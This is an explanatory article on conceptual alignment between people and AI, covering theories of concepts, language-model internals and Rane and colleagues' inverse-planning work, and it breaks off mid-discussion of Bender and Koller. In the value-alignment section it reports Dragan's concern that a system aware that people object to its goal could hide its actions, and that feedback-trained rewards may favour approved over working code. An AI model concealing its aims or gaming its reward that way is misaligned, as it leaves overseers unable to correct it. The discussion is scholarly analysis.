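# Human-AI conceptual alignment: what it would mean for a model to understand concepts as people do

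## Concepts, understanding and conceptual alignment

Conceptual alignment, which some papers call concept alignment, is agreement between people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system in the concepts they use. A concept here is a mental or computational representation used to sort things into kinds and to reason about them. Researchers in this area want a word such as "bird" or "pedestrian" to mean the same thing to the person who types it and to the system that acts on it. Their work draws on the psychology of categories and on recent attempts to look inside language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many disputes in both fields also arise in work on conceptual alignment.

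### What a concept is

A person's concept of birds is different from the birds themselves. Gregory Murphy, a psychologist at New York University, makes this distinction in *Categories and Concepts*, a chapter in Noba's online textbook series, because someone's concept can be wrong about the things it represents. Philosophers use the term "extension" for the set of things a concept applies to.

People use concepts to apply what they have learned to new things. Someone who recognizes an unfamiliar species as a bird can infer that it probably lays eggs. Lupyan (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Categorization*, calls the first step generalization and the second inference.

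Researchers still disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists mental representations, abilities and abstract objects (such as the meanings of words) as the main candidates. Cognitive scientists mostly treat concepts as representations, partly to explain how people can form an unlimited number of new thoughts from a limited stock of parts. On the ability view, having the concept of a bird is just being able to tell birds from other things and draw inferences about them. The dispute matters when testing a machine because a quiz measures abilities, so the tester has to infer the representation behind them or look for it by other means.

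The oldest account of concepts, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, treats a concept as a definition, a list of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. The stock example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. Birds are harder to define, because "a feathered animal that flies" leaves out the penguin and the ostrich. A zoologist can fix the definition, but it still does not explain how people behave. Most people judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin. In experiments that Lupyan describes, people who learned that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans do were more likely to conclude that all birds do than people who learned the same thing about penguins. People are also inconsistent about borderline cases. When the psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg asked the same people questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" twice, two weeks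 apart, the answers on borderline items changed up to 22 percent of the time, according to Murphy's Noba chapter.

This means that a definition cannot be all there is to a person's concept, but it doesn't prove that people have no definitions in their heads. People also rate a triangle with three equal sides as a better triangle than one with three different sides, even though "triangle" has a clear definition.

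Prototype theory holds that people represent a category as a summary of weighted features. For birds, wings and feathers have very high weights, eating worms has a lower one, and living in Antarctica has a lower one still, though not zero. To classify an animal, a person compares its features with this list. A robin matches well and quickly, a penguin less well. The classic evidence comes from Posner and Keele, who in 1968 taught people to sort dot patterns made by randomly displacing the dots of hidden originals. The learners never saw the originals during training, yet they later classified the originals better than new distortions, as if they had worked out the average of the patterns they had seen.

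Exemplar theorists deny that any such summary exists. On their account, a person's concept of a bird consists of the birds she remembers. To classify a new animal, she compares it with the remembered members of each category, adds up the similarities for each category, and picks the category with the highest total. Allen and Brooks (1991) supported this account by teaching people an explicit rule for classifying detailed items, then showing them new items that closely resembled an old one but belonged to a different category under the rule. People often classified the new items by resemblance instead of by the rule. Exemplar theory has done better than its rivals in most head-to-head experiments, but those experiments usually have people study a few items repeatedly, which is not how people learn everyday categories such as squirrels.

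Neither theory explains why some features belong together. Birds have eyes, feet and skin as reliably as they have wings, but nobody thinks of eyes as part of what makes something a bird. A third group of psychologists, who hold the "theory theory", think a concept works like a term in a small scientific theory. People know that wings enable flight, and this knowledge tells them which features matter. Children reason this way early. Two-and-a-half-year-olds who saw a picture of a typical bird and heard that it lives in a nest often went by looks, and judged that a stegosaurus of similar shape lives in a nest but a dodo does not. They were more likely to go by category when the experimenters called the animals by their category names. Frank Keil told people about a raccoon that someone had dyed and surgically altered to look and smell like a skunk, and adults and children over four agreed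 that it was still a raccoon.

The weakness of the theory theory makes it hard to compare minds. If a concept depends on its place in a whole body of beliefs, two people with different beliefs about birds have different concepts of a bird, and an ornithologist and a six-year-old would never be talking about the same thing. It helps to distinguish the concept from the conception, which is the body of beliefs, examples and associations that a particular person or system attaches to the concept. The ornithologist and the child can share the concept of a bird even though their conceptions differ enormously.

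Many researchers now accept that people use several of these structures at once: prototypes for quick sorting, remembered examples where they have them, and causal knowledge for considered judgments. A machine could therefore match people on one structure but not another. Language models reproduce human typicality ratings, and they generalize more readily from robins than from penguins, as Lupyan notes. This match is surprising for systems trained almost entirely on text, but it concerns prototype structure and is little evidence of whether the same model would recognize that the altered raccoon is still a raccoon.

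### What is inside a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how it does this. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or meaningless fragments; a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be thought of as encoding the token's possible meanings. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, where a mechanism called attention adds information from the rest of the passage. The vector for "bat" might begin with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. The model uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

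During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions on an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it further on examples of how to follow instructions and on human ratings of its answers. Many recent models also process images, audio or video by converting them into tokens.

Nobody programs a definition of a bird, or of anything else, into the model, but something that works like a concept may form anyway. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain why in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A text may refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in another language. A model that connects these descriptions will predict the following words better than one that does not, so training favors internal states that unify them. Researchers call such states features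 and think of each one as a direction in the space of possible vectors. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for descriptions in several languages and for photographs. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether a language model understands a subject, such as birds or arithmetic, may be asking one of three questions. The first is about competence, or whether the model can do what someone who understood the subject could do, including on cases that are new to it. The second is about mechanism, or what happens inside the model when it succeeds. The third is whether the model understands the subject as people do. The answers can differ, and much of the public disagreement over AI understanding comes from treating evidence about one question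 as if it settled another.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use addition as a simple test case in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. A system that has memorized a large table of sums isn't competent at addition, even though it gets every sum in the table right, because it can't answer sums outside it. A system that has learned a general procedure is competent, and Millière and Rathkopf argue that it is no less competent if its procedure differs from the one children learn at school. They call the habit of assuming otherwise "mechanistic chauvinism".

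The training method does not reveal the mechanism either. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the training objective fixes what a model is rewarded for but leaves open how it does the job. They are replying to the common argument that a model trained only to predict the next token can only have learned which words tend to follow which. In their view, a single model contains many mechanisms, from memorized passages and shallow word statistics to compact general procedures, and the useful question is which of them is at work on a given task. This seems right, and it complicates testing, because one correct answer about birds may come from a general procedure and the next from a memorized passage.

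*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is one of several recent works that distinguish human understanding from other kinds. It accepts that models have functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Even very strong evidence of competence has not settled whether models understand concepts as people do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof has roughly 17 million lines and passed all the machine checks that Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Those checks don't show how Claude represents a prime number or whether a mathematician represents it in the same way. The abstract of a talk, *How would we know if a machine "has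 concepts"?* (2026), draws a sharper contrast with people, describing current models as succeeding and failing in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, including children and brain-injured patients.

Conceptual alignment is mostly about how a system's concepts compare with people's, but it does not require all of human understanding. A system might sort birds from bats exactly as people do, and reason about them in the same way, without having enjoyed birdsong.

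### Performance and competence

Researchers studying a model's concepts usually have to start from its answers, which are an imperfect guide. Cognitive scientists have a standard distinction for this problem, between performance and competence, which comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf restate it in terms that fit machines. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats on an exam performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite being competent.

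A model that has seen the test questions during training is like the cheating student. Moral tests raise the same worry, though less obviously. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model's good answers in moral scenarios do not establish the moral understanding we would normally assume in a person who gave them.

A model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested, and this is easy to overlook. In one experiment that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Hu and Frank tested whether models were sensitive to grammar. They could ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, or they could check directly which one the model assigned a higher probability. The direct check gave different and often better results. Judging grammar when asked is an additional skill, and the models' weakness in it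 had partly hidden what they could do. Comparisons with people can also underestimate models if the test conditions are unequal. An earlier study had found that people beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received nothing. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

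Language models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

Researchers can err by crediting a model with a human capacity because its output looks human, or by denying it a capacity because it fails in an unfamiliar way or falls short of a standard that people would not meet either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the second error anthropodenial, the primatologist Frans de Waal's term.

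The distinction is harder to apply to concepts than to grammar, because whether a failure counts as interference or as the very thing under test depends on which concept the tester is asking about. A case from Keller and Eisenmann illustrates this. In a classic psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the person taking the test has to say what the finder believes is inside. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, often passed. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model still answered as if the finder had been fooled. It seemed not to grasp what a belief is. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors went away once the text spelled out that a person can see into a transparent bag. The model may have been competent about beliefs but lacked a good part of what people mean by "transparent", so the same error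 could be interference in a test of belief and a real failure in a test of transparency.

### The proposal for concept alignment

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) made agreement in concepts a research aim in its own right. They criticized discussion of AI alignment for dealing almost entirely with values, and argued that people and AI systems need to agree on concepts before anyone can try to align values.

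Their examples involve people as well as machines. A young child watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes afterwards that the tall glass holds more. The child does not yet have the adult's concept of volume, so the two may struggle to agree on a fair way to share the juice, even if both want to be fair. The machine example is an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Its labels would have looked correct as long as every wolf stood in snow, but a photograph of a wolf on grass could have exposed the mismatch.

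Rane and colleagues propose the goal of communication with AI systems that is "functionally equivalent to natural language communication among humans." Their concern is with systems that take part in ordinary life, such as self-driving cars, where mistakes that no human driver would make can be catastrophic. They do not want machines to think like people in everything, and they accept that unfamiliar thinking may be desirable in a search for new ideas. They mention the Go program AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players with a move that the player said no human would have made.

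Rane and colleagues base their standard for how much agreement is enough on what people can reasonably assume about one another. Two people talking about an apple may have different apples in mind, one red and sweet, the other green and tart, and still understand each other. Psychologists could find out what people share by studying when children can recognize an apple by sight, know what it is like to bite into one, and use the word reliably, and what kinds of apple adults tend to think of. An AI system should then share at least that much and be able to adjust in conversation, as a person does on hearing that the apple is green. Someone from a region without apples would fall short of the standard at first, but could say so and catch up. Rane and colleagues want stronger proof from a machine than from a person, because people can rely on having similar bodies and experiences, which a machine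 lacks.

This standard has the advantage of being achievable, since it requires of machines only what people manage with each other. But it is a sketch. The paper reports no experiment, and its ages and proportions for "apple" are made up for illustration. The paper also acknowledges that people often disagree about what words like "love" and "democracy" mean, so it is unclear what a reasonable person may assume about them.

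A deeper difficulty is that the goal does not fit well with the rest of the argument. Functional equivalence depends on how conversations go, so a system with thoroughly alien internals could in principle achieve it. Yet Rane and colleagues also draw on W. V. O. Quine's argument that behavior never fully determines what a speaker means. They conclude that fluent use of language is not enough and that mutual understanding should be judged by shared conceptual structure. Very thorough behavioral tests can satisfy someone who cares about the stated goal, but someone who accepts Quine's argument will also want to look inside the model.

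### Conceptual, value and representational alignment

The word "alignment" has several related senses. Value alignment is agreement between an AI system's goals or conduct and what people value. Rane and colleagues quote definitions on which an aligned system does what it morally ought to do, or acts in accordance with human principles and objectives, and they find all of them poorly specified. Agreement in concepts does not guarantee agreement in values. A poacher and a conservationist can share the same detailed concept of an eagle while disagreeing about whether to protect it.

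Representational alignment is a measure of how closely the similarity structures of two systems, such as a model and a group of people, match. A researcher might take a few dozen animals, compare the model's internal vectors for each pair, and ask people how similar each pair is. If robin is close to sparrow and far from penguin in both sets of results, and the other pairs also match, representational alignment is high. The method doesn't require agreement on what any single vector means, so it is convenient for comparing a brain, a survey and a neural network.

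A high score shows the kind of correspondence that Rane and colleagues call a clue. They say it does not guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way. For example, a model might give "eagle" the same neighbors as a birdwatcher would, yet apply the word to a kite, or never use the similarity when it answers a question about birds.

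## How a mistaken concept leads to a mistaken value

The 2024 proposal for concept alignment reports no experiment, but its lead author had already tested part of the idea. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how a machine that misjudges the concepts a person is using can draw the wrong conclusion about what that person wants. The paper opens with the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. An observer who assumes the pedestrian knows about the bike lane might conclude that the pedestrian is trying to get hit by a bicycle.

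People rarely make this mistake, but a common method for teaching machines what people value can lead straight to it.

### Inferring what someone values

The method is inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which rates how good each action is in each situation, and the machine searches for the behavior that gets the most reward. In the inverse version, the machine observes someone's behavior and looks for the reward function that would make it sensible. Rane and colleagues treat rewards as a stand-in for values. Unlike simply copying people, this method lets the machine apply what it learned to new situations. For example, a machine that has seen someone avoid spinach at home can predict that they will avoid it in a restaurant.

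To do this, the machine needs a description of how the world works. The transition function, T, gives the probability of each possible next situation after each action. The machine then takes a candidate reward function, R, and calculates how likely someone who wanted R would be to follow the path it observed, multiplying together the probabilities of the individual steps. Bayes's rule turns this into a probability for R itself:

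P(R | path) = P(path | R) × P(R) / P(path)

Here P(R) is how plausible R was before the machine saw anything. The calculation assumes that the person usually, but not always, takes the best step. The best step depends on T, and the standard method uses the true T, so it also assumes that the person knows how the world works as well as the machine does.

People usually plan with less than this. Mark Ho, one of the coauthors, had earlier worked on a theory called value-guided construal. In this theory, people plan with a simplified picture of a situation, called a construal, which they choose by weighing how good a plan it supports against the effort of keeping its parts in mind. A driver overtaking on a highway needs to think about the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but can leave out a car parked by the roadside because it would not change the plan. In the experiments in *People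 construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), the theory predicted which obstacles in a maze people were aware of and could later recall.

Rane and colleagues add the construal to the inference. They write T̃ for the transition function as the person pictures it, and have the machine infer it together with the reward:

P(R, T̃ | path) = P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(path)

The machine now calculates how likely the path would be for someone who wants R and plans as if the world worked according to T̃. Adding up the results for every T̃ gives the overall probability of each R.

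### The bakery and the fast-food shop

Rane and colleagues illustrate the difference with a story about Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. She strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast-food shop. But the only way into the bakery's closed courtyard is through buildings she thinks are locked. They are actually unlocked, but she doesn't realize this, so she goes to the fast-food shop.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose an observer sees Alice make three trips. On the first, she can reach the bakery by an open route, and she goes there. On the other two, she could reach the bakery only by going through unlocked buildings, and she goes to the fast-food shop. The observer initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer either shop and assumes that she follows her preference 95 percent of the time.

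An observer who infers only rewards treats all three trips as free choices. If Alice prefers the bakery, the probability of what she did is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.002. If she prefers fast food, it is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045. The second number is 19 times the first, so the observer gives only a 5 percent chance that Alice prefers the bakery.

An observer who uses joint inference also considers whether Alice knows that the buildings are unlocked, again starting with even odds. If she does not know, the fast-food shop is the only one that seems reachable to her on the last two trips, so she goes there whatever she prefers. The table gives the probability of her three trips in each case.

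| | Prefers the bakery | Prefers fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the buildings are unlocked | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Does not know | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

The bakery column accounts for about 91 percent of the total, so this observer concludes that Alice probably prefers the bakery and probably does not know about the buildings.

The answer depends on the observer's prior beliefs and on the first trip. An observer who had thought there was only a 5 percent chance that Alice didn't know about the unlocked buildings would end up about 52 percent confident that she prefers the bakery. Without the first trip, joint inference with even odds gives only about a 35 percent probability that she prefers it, because someone who sees no way into the courtyard behaves the same way whichever shop she prefers. Considering construals therefore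 helps the observer only if Alice has had some chance to show her preference.

### How large the loss can be

Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the cost of ignoring construals. They take it from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, who studied machines that learn from an expert in a different environment, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on another kind of car. Viano and colleagues compared what such a machine achieves with what it would have achieved by learning from an expert in its own environment. They proved that the difference in total reward satisfies

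difference ≤ γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × D

The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Rmax is the largest reward or penalty possible on a single step. D measures the mismatch between the two transition functions. The absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities are added up for each situation and action, and D is the largest of these sums. Its maximum is 2, which occurs when the two functions have no possible outcomes in common for some situation and action. Rane and colleagues apply the formula to the true T and the person's T̃.

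With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the bound on the loss is 90 times the mismatch D, so a mismatch of 0.1 gives a bound of 9 and a mismatch of 2 gives a bound of 180. Rewards between −1 and 1 per step, discounted at this rate, always add up to between −10 and 10, so the loss can never exceed 20. The bound is therefore uninformative when the mismatch is above about 0.22, where it exceeds 20.

Alice's case has the largest possible mismatch, because she would certainly get through the unlocked door in reality but certainly would not in her picture of it. At this discount rate, the formula is therefore uninformative about the example that motivates it. Rane and colleagues say that the risk "grows rapidly" with the mismatch, but only the upper limit on the loss is sure to grow, and the actual loss could be zero. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but a loss of this size need not be typical.

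Applying the theorem to construals also changes the situation it describes, from an expert acting in an environment that really is different to someone like Alice, who walks through the real city with the wrong picture of it. This makes little difference for Alice because she never tries the doors, but it would matter for a driver who forgets about ice, plans to go straight and then skids.

### Simulated walkers and human judges

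The bound doesn't show whether the mistake happens in practice, so Rane and colleagues built a version of Alice's problem in grid worlds, simple mazes made of squares. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks of blue squares. Dark blue squares stop movement, like locked buildings, but light blue squares, called notches, let a walker through. Some simulated walkers understood the notches, and others treated every block as solid. Each kind of walker could prefer either goal, which made four scenarios. Each scenario had a path through each of three mazes.

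The hard scenario has the same structure as the three trips to the shops. The walker prefers pink but does not understand notches, and can reach the pink goal without them in only one of the three mazes, so the path ends at pink once and at yellow twice. Inferring rewards alone led to the confident but wrong conclusion that yellow was worth more. Joint inference correctly favored pink. Both methods identified the preferred goal in the other three scenarios.

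Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realized that the notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink. In the hard scenario, 70 percent got the preference right, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the others. This is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but the other 30 percent made the same mistake as the reward-only method.

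People's judgments of the walkers' preferences correlated at 0.970 with joint inference and 0.757 with reward-only inference. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios. Both values can be reproduced by assuming that the two methods were certain of every answer and disagreed only in the hard scenario, so the correlations add little beyond that one disagreement.

The instructions also helped participants by explaining that a walker might not be paying attention to the notches, so a goal might seem inaccessible. The study is good evidence that people can reason about someone else's construal when they know it might differ from their own, but weaker evidence that they think of this possibility unprompted.

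### Is agreement in concepts a prerequisite?

Reward-only inference found the right preference in three of the four scenarios without considering construals. This supports a weaker claim than the word "prerequisite" in the paper's title, which suggests that a machine can't get people's values right without first getting their concepts right. The paper concludes more cautiously that without concept alignment, value alignment "may often be impossible".

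Moreover, Alice probably lacks a belief, not a concept. She presumably knows what an unlocked building is but doesn't believe that these particular buildings are unlocked. The instructions to participants even described the task as inferring each walker's "beliefs and preferences". Most of the everyday cases that Rane and colleagues mention are similar. A driver who merges into a car in the blind spot has the concept of a car. Someone who never applies for a government benefit because they haven't heard of it may still understand what a benefit is. The bike lane could be a real case of a missing concept if the pedestrian came from a place without bike lanes and had never learned to divide a street that way.

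The formula treats all these cases alike, because T̃ describes only how a person expects the world to behave. This is fine for predicting Alice's next trip, but the difference between the cases matters more to someone who wants to help her. A single sentence would correct her belief, whereas a person who lacks a concept may need to be taught it.

The observer knows about the unlocked buildings and wrongly assumes that Alice does too, so the mistake doesn't come from its own concepts. It can get her preference right by keeping track of her picture of the city alongside its own, without adopting hers. Similarly, an adult can understand that a child thinks a taller glass must hold more juice without believing it. The study therefore better supports the claim that machines need to model people's concepts than the claim that they need to share them.

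A thought experiment in *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) comes closer to showing that a machine's goals depend on its own concepts. Programmers train a system to produce diamond, using examples labeled by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. Later the system develops a better model, built from protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool no longer finds any atoms in it. The goal hasn't changed, but the system is now indifferent between almost all outcomes. Ideally it would work out that a nucleus with six protons is a carbon atom, but Soares knew of no reliable way to make it do so. The example supports the idea that a system needs a concept of something in order to value it. It doesn't show that the concept must be the one people use, since any concept that picked out the same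 stones would do.

Another limitation of the grid-world study is that the researchers told the machine which construals were possible. A real street has countless features that a person might overlook, and Rane and colleagues accept that a hard-coded list would not cover them. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), again with Ho as a coauthor, extended the work in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars, then tried to recover those tendencies from 125 drives by each driver. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a heavy penalty that even drivers who tended to ignore parked cars usually took them into account, so the tendency had little effect on their driving.

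Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether some reward function could describe people's behavior well enough even if people don't plan with full information. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice and who crossed two icy gaps between cones about equally often. They then let inverse reinforcement learning add a bonus for driving on ice between cones and adjust the discount rate and the amount of random behavior. The best imitation it found was more erratic than the original driver, largely avoided the second gap and sometimes failed to reach the destination. At least in this case, adding a bonus for ice could not make up for leaving out the driver's inattention.

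In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. They recovered the attention biases of 215 drivers, all simulated, from about 12 minutes of driving each. However, they had specified in advance which three kinds of bias to look for, and they gave the method the drivers' true rewards. The bakery problem is harder because the observer also has to infer the reward.

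### Understanding without motivation

A machine might correctly infer what Alice wants and how she sees the city, yet still do nothing to help her. Soares argues that a system must be built to pursue human intentions as well as understand them. In his analogy with evolution, people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but they have not concluded that contraceptives are wrong. Rane and colleagues could still be right that conceptual alignment is a prerequisite for value alignment, since a prerequisite need not be sufficient. But if Soares is right, even complete agreement in concepts would leave a large part of value alignment undone.

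In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building uses an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user asks for the mother to be as far as possible from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the point is how complex a goal one would have to give a machine, not what the machine could understand. He rejects the interpretation of some readers, who took the essay as a prediction that machines would be unable to understand what people value.

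Language models have since made the difference more visible. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) recalls that about a decade earlier she worried that a robot told to clean up a room would not know that people care about the elaborate house of cards in it. Google's Gemini model now knows this when asked. She now worries that developers train systems on a reward learned from human feedback instead of training them to pursue what the model knows people want. That reward may favor something slightly different, such as writing code that gets approved instead of code that works.

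Dragan adds a reason to think that understanding what people want without being motivated to do it could be worse than not understanding it. A system that knows people would object to its goal has a reason to hide what it is doing, whereas one that wrongly believes people want that goal would act openly, giving them a chance to correct it. On this view, improving a machine's grasp of human concepts without changing its goals could make it harder to supervise.

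The main reply comes from Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett accepts that understanding and caring are different but thinks the objection skips a step. Developers have to specify what people value in a form a machine can use, as well as get the machine to care about it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an average person, and it did so in words anyone could inspect. Developers might therefore use such a model's answers as the specification. Barnett concludes that specifying values is easier than Soares and Yudkowsky used to suggest, but that getting a machine to care about them remains unsolved. If this is right, shared concepts help developers specify a machine's goal as well as helping the machine predict people.

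Dragan thinks asking the model is a promising approach, but her example shows why developers could not yet depend on it. One model was asked whether it would do something that only made people think they were happy if making them truly well off were very costly. It said no when it had to explain its answer, and yes when it had to reply with a single word. An answer that changes with how the model has to reply is a poor training target, even without considering borderline cases of values such as honesty.

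Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, questions how separate understanding and motivation are. He imagines a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers can't settle in advance every question about what counts as a paperclip, such as whether a staple does, or a clip 20 nanometers long, or one that nobody will ever use because the machine has turned all the people and paper into more clips. The machine would therefore have to work out for itself what its goal is. Petersen argues that it would do this by trying to make its beliefs and goals fit together, and that this would lead it to ask why its designers wanted paperclips and eventually to reason ethically, taking everyone's goals into account.

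The doubtful step is from learning why the designers wanted paperclips to wanting them for the same reason, a step people don't take when they use contraceptives. Petersen answers that a machine able to copy and split itself would see no sharp line between its own future goals and those of its successors, or between its present goals and those of its makers. But a machine could accept that the line is blurred and still prefer its current goals. Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, and concedes that the argument does not protect against one whose goal is simple enough to write down exactly.

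## What it takes for a machine to have the same concept

A machine could keep track of people's concepts, as the observer did with Alice's picture of the city, without sharing them. Philosophers disagree about what more it would take to share them, and about whether a system trained on text could. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

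In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, Butlin (2021) imagines a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests a diagnosis. When a patient types "I have a rash", the chatbot can understand only if it has the concept of a rash, even though it has no skin and has never seen any. Whether its concept is the same as the patient's depends on whether "same" refers to content, cognitive significance or conception, which Butlin distinguishes.

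The content of a concept is what it refers to. If the patient's concept and the chatbot's concept both refer to rashes, they have the same content. Cognitive significance is harder to define. People once had separate concepts of the morning star and the evening star, before discovering that both were Venus. These concepts had the same content but differed in cognitive significance, because it was not obvious to the people who had them that they referred to one thing. Butlin takes an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, in which two people watching a television interview don't realize that the man on the screen is someone they see on the train every morning. One of them says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen, and the other thinks this is about the man on the train. They have misunderstood each other even though they are thinking of the same person.

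A dermatologist's conception of a rash, which includes all the beliefs attached to it, is far richer than a patient's, yet the two can discuss the rash without difficulty. Butlin therefore requires a machine's concepts to match people's in content but allows its conceptions to differ considerably. He expects cognitive significance to need no separate attention in most cases, because people who share a word usually assume it means the same to both of them. His requirement is weaker than the one Rane and colleagues set with their apple example, which also demands substantial overlap in conceptions.

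### Functions and free recombination

Something inside the machine still has to refer to rashes. Butlin explains how it could in terms of functions. A representation has the function of carrying information about something, and it is inaccurate when it fails to do so. The parts of a designed system get their functions from the function of the whole. The medical chatbot is supposed to diagnose patients, so it needs an internal record of whether the patient has a rash, and if the record is wrong, the diagnosis will probably be wrong too. The record refers to rashes because its function is to carry information about them.

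OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had the different task of continuing a text in a likely way. This required it to represent the word "rash" and the words that tend to appear near it. Butlin argues that because nothing in this task concerned skin, nothing inside GPT-3 referred to skin.

On Butlin's view, only the functions that shaped a system when its makers built it determine what its internal states are about. One objection is that GPT-3 knew facts, since it answered 64.3 percent of the questions in one trivia test without any helpful context. If it could identify Richard I as the king of England immediately before John, it seems to have represented something about kings. Butlin replies that it may only have represented that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He prefers this explanation because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions as well. The fact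 that people used GPT-3 to answer questions about the world does not meet his condition. Someone can likewise open a tin of paint with a screwdriver, though the manufacturer did not shape it for that purpose.

Butlin adds another condition, which the philosopher Gareth Evans called the generality constraint, because a representation can be about something without being a concept. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, an animal that can think "my skin is red" and "this plant is green" has concepts only if it could also think "my skin is green" and "this plant is red".

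Butlin takes weaker and stronger versions of the constraint from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. An animal could satisfy the weaker version even if it could think "this fruit is blue" only when a blue fruit was in front of it, and could do nothing useful with the thought. The stronger version requires a thinker to put the parts of a thought together without such a prompt. A good medical chatbot would need this ability to guess that a patient with a rash has shingles and then choose a question that tests the guess.

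### Arguments that form is not enough

Butlin assumes that a computer could have concepts if it were built for the right job. John Searle argued that no program could produce real understanding just by running, because programs manipulate symbols only according to their shapes, and that is not enough to understand what the symbols mean.

Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment supports the second premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes an English speaker who knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with large batches of Chinese writing. Following rules written in English, this person matches incoming Chinese symbols with others and passes out answers that look like a native speaker's. The person doesn't understand a word of them, and Searle thought that a computer running the same program wouldn't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's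 *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this narrow conclusion from Searle's broader one, that minds must come from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person is only one part of the room, and any understanding would belong to the whole system. Searle answered that the person could memorize all the rules, leave the room and still not understand Chinese. His critics responded that the person's ignorance is weak evidence about what the memorized program is doing. Neither side has found a case that the other must accept. The argument also applies equally to every program, so it can't distinguish a system that has the concept of a rash from one that doesn't.

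In 1990, Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, a narrower question about how symbols could come to be about the world, whether or not the system using them understands anything. Grounding is the connection between a word or internal state and the thing or experience it is about. Someone who speaks no language could not learn this connection from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, because each definition leads only to more symbols.

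Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this worry to language models. They define meaning as a relation, M, which pairs expressions with the intentions that people use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

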